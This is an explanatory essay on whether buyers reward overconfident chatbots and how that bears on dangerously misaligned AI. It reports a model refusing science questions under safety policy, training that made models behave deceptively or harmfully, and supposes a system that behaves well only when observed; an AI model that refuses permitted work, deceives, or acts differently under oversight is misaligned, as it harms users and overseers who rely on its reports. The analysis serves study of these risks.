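Gemini 4 Carbon wins on this test, but Claude Fable 5.1 would win on one that counted only right answers. Gemini is the better choice for a buyer if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A lawyer who has to cite cases in court should probably choose Gemini, while someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer Claude.

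A test can also penalise caution heavily. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when a tester counted Claude Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% and its rank fell from second to 94th. The model had refused because of its developer's safety policies, not because it lacked the answers, but the same scoring rule would penalise an honest "I don't know" just as much.

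### Whether overclaiming is cheaper for a developer

Like a human adviser, a developer can easily make its product sound more confident. But developers also have strong reasons to improve accuracy, because a more accurate model is better at nearly everything customers pay for, including work they can check. Scores on AA-Omniscience suggest that developers are improving accuracy.

It is less clear whether developers have much reason to make models admit ignorance. Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a leading developer can sell a model that declines or only partly answers more than a third of hard factual questions. Some business customers also demand caution. Artificial Analysis and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, run a test of legal work in which a document gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

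The ratings in Nahar and colleagues' study suggest that consumers would punish a chatbot for declining to answer. But someone annoyed by a refusal may keep paying, and someone who enjoys a false answer may cancel after discovering the mistake. Test scores and satisfaction ratings can't show which happens more often. A researcher could find out by comparing how many customers stay with versions of a chatbot that differ only in how often they decline to answer. Comparing developers' error rates with their market shares would be weaker evidence, because products also differ in price, ability and advertising.

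Whether the market rewards overconfident AI systems may depend on who is buying. A company that tests several models on its own documents can see which one makes serious mistakes, while a person who asks about a rash usually can't. The same developer could therefore have good reason to sell a cautious model to businesses and a more assertive one to the public.

### From confidently wrong to dangerously misaligned

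A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users didn't intend, and dangerously misaligned if pursuing them could cause serious harm. El and Zou use the word more broadly, to include misleading sales pitches and populist speeches. A chatbot that confidently gives the wrong date for a battle may have learned to guess because guessing earned better scores, and needn't be misaligned in the narrower sense.

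Evidence that buyers reward confidence shows that they can miss a fault in a product. That is some reason to doubt that the market would protect people from misaligned systems, but it doesn't show that such systems exist or that buyers would favour them. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs further premises:

1. Some of the systems that developers could sell have harmful aims.
2. Buyers either can't detect those aims or prefer the systems for some other reason.
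3. Developers also miss the problem, or sell the systems anyway.
4. The systems have enough ability and freedom to act on their aims.

The evidence about confidence has almost no bearing on the first premise. El and Zou cite a more relevant experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples made it behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated situations. If training a model to please audiences had similar side effects, competition could produce worse faults than the ones buyers were rewarding. But Betley and colleagues deliberately used unsafe examples, and rewarding a confident tone may not have the same effect. In El and Zou's own experiment, training with one simulated audience made social media posts more likely to encourage harmful behaviour, while training with the other made them slightly less likely to do so on average.

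The second premise has a different problem, which is that buyers can't see a system's hidden aims. Overconfidence can spread through a market because buyers notice confidence and like it. A hidden aim would attract customers only if it came with something visible, such as greater persuasiveness. Without such a link, buyers would fail to remove misaligned systems from the market but wouldn't make them more common.

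Buyers would probably fail to remove them, because rare faults are hard to notice. Suppose a system does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. A customer who has 100 conversations with it has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The main objection to the third premise is that a developer with records of ten million conversations would have about 1,000 cases to find. Developers can also test a system before selling it and act on problems that customers never notice. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system blocked them, but they found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media.

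More information helps only if the developer recognises the harm and wants to prevent it. A system that behaved well whenever it was likely to be observed might leave few signs of harm in the developer's records. And brokerages could see how inaccurate their stock analysts were, but still kept some inaccurate ones whose optimism was good for business. El and Zou similarly argue that the harm from deceptive AI products usually falls on the public unless a court holds the company liable. A catastrophe would harm the developer too, but a company that thought one unlikely might still take the risk.

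How confident AI developers sound may matter more than how confident their chatbots sound. A company that claims its system is safe is giving expert advice about its own product. Customers can't easily check the claim, serious failures may be rare, and a cautious rival could lose business by admitting doubts. Human experts tend to get away with overclaiming under these conditions. If the same is true of developers, buyers could end up preferring the one that sounds surest about safety, regardless of what its systems aim to do.

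The fourth premise depends on what people let AI systems do. A chatbot that only answers questions has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can move money or run software without asking permission. Overconfidence could increase the risk, because people may give more freedom to a system that seems reliable. Overconfidence could also cause serious harm without any misalignment, for example if a chatbot wrongly assured an engineer that a damaged valve was safe.

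Better calibration would help with the damaged valve, because the engineer would know to check. It would do much less about harmful aims, because a system could pass every calibration test and still pursue aims that nobody had asked it about.
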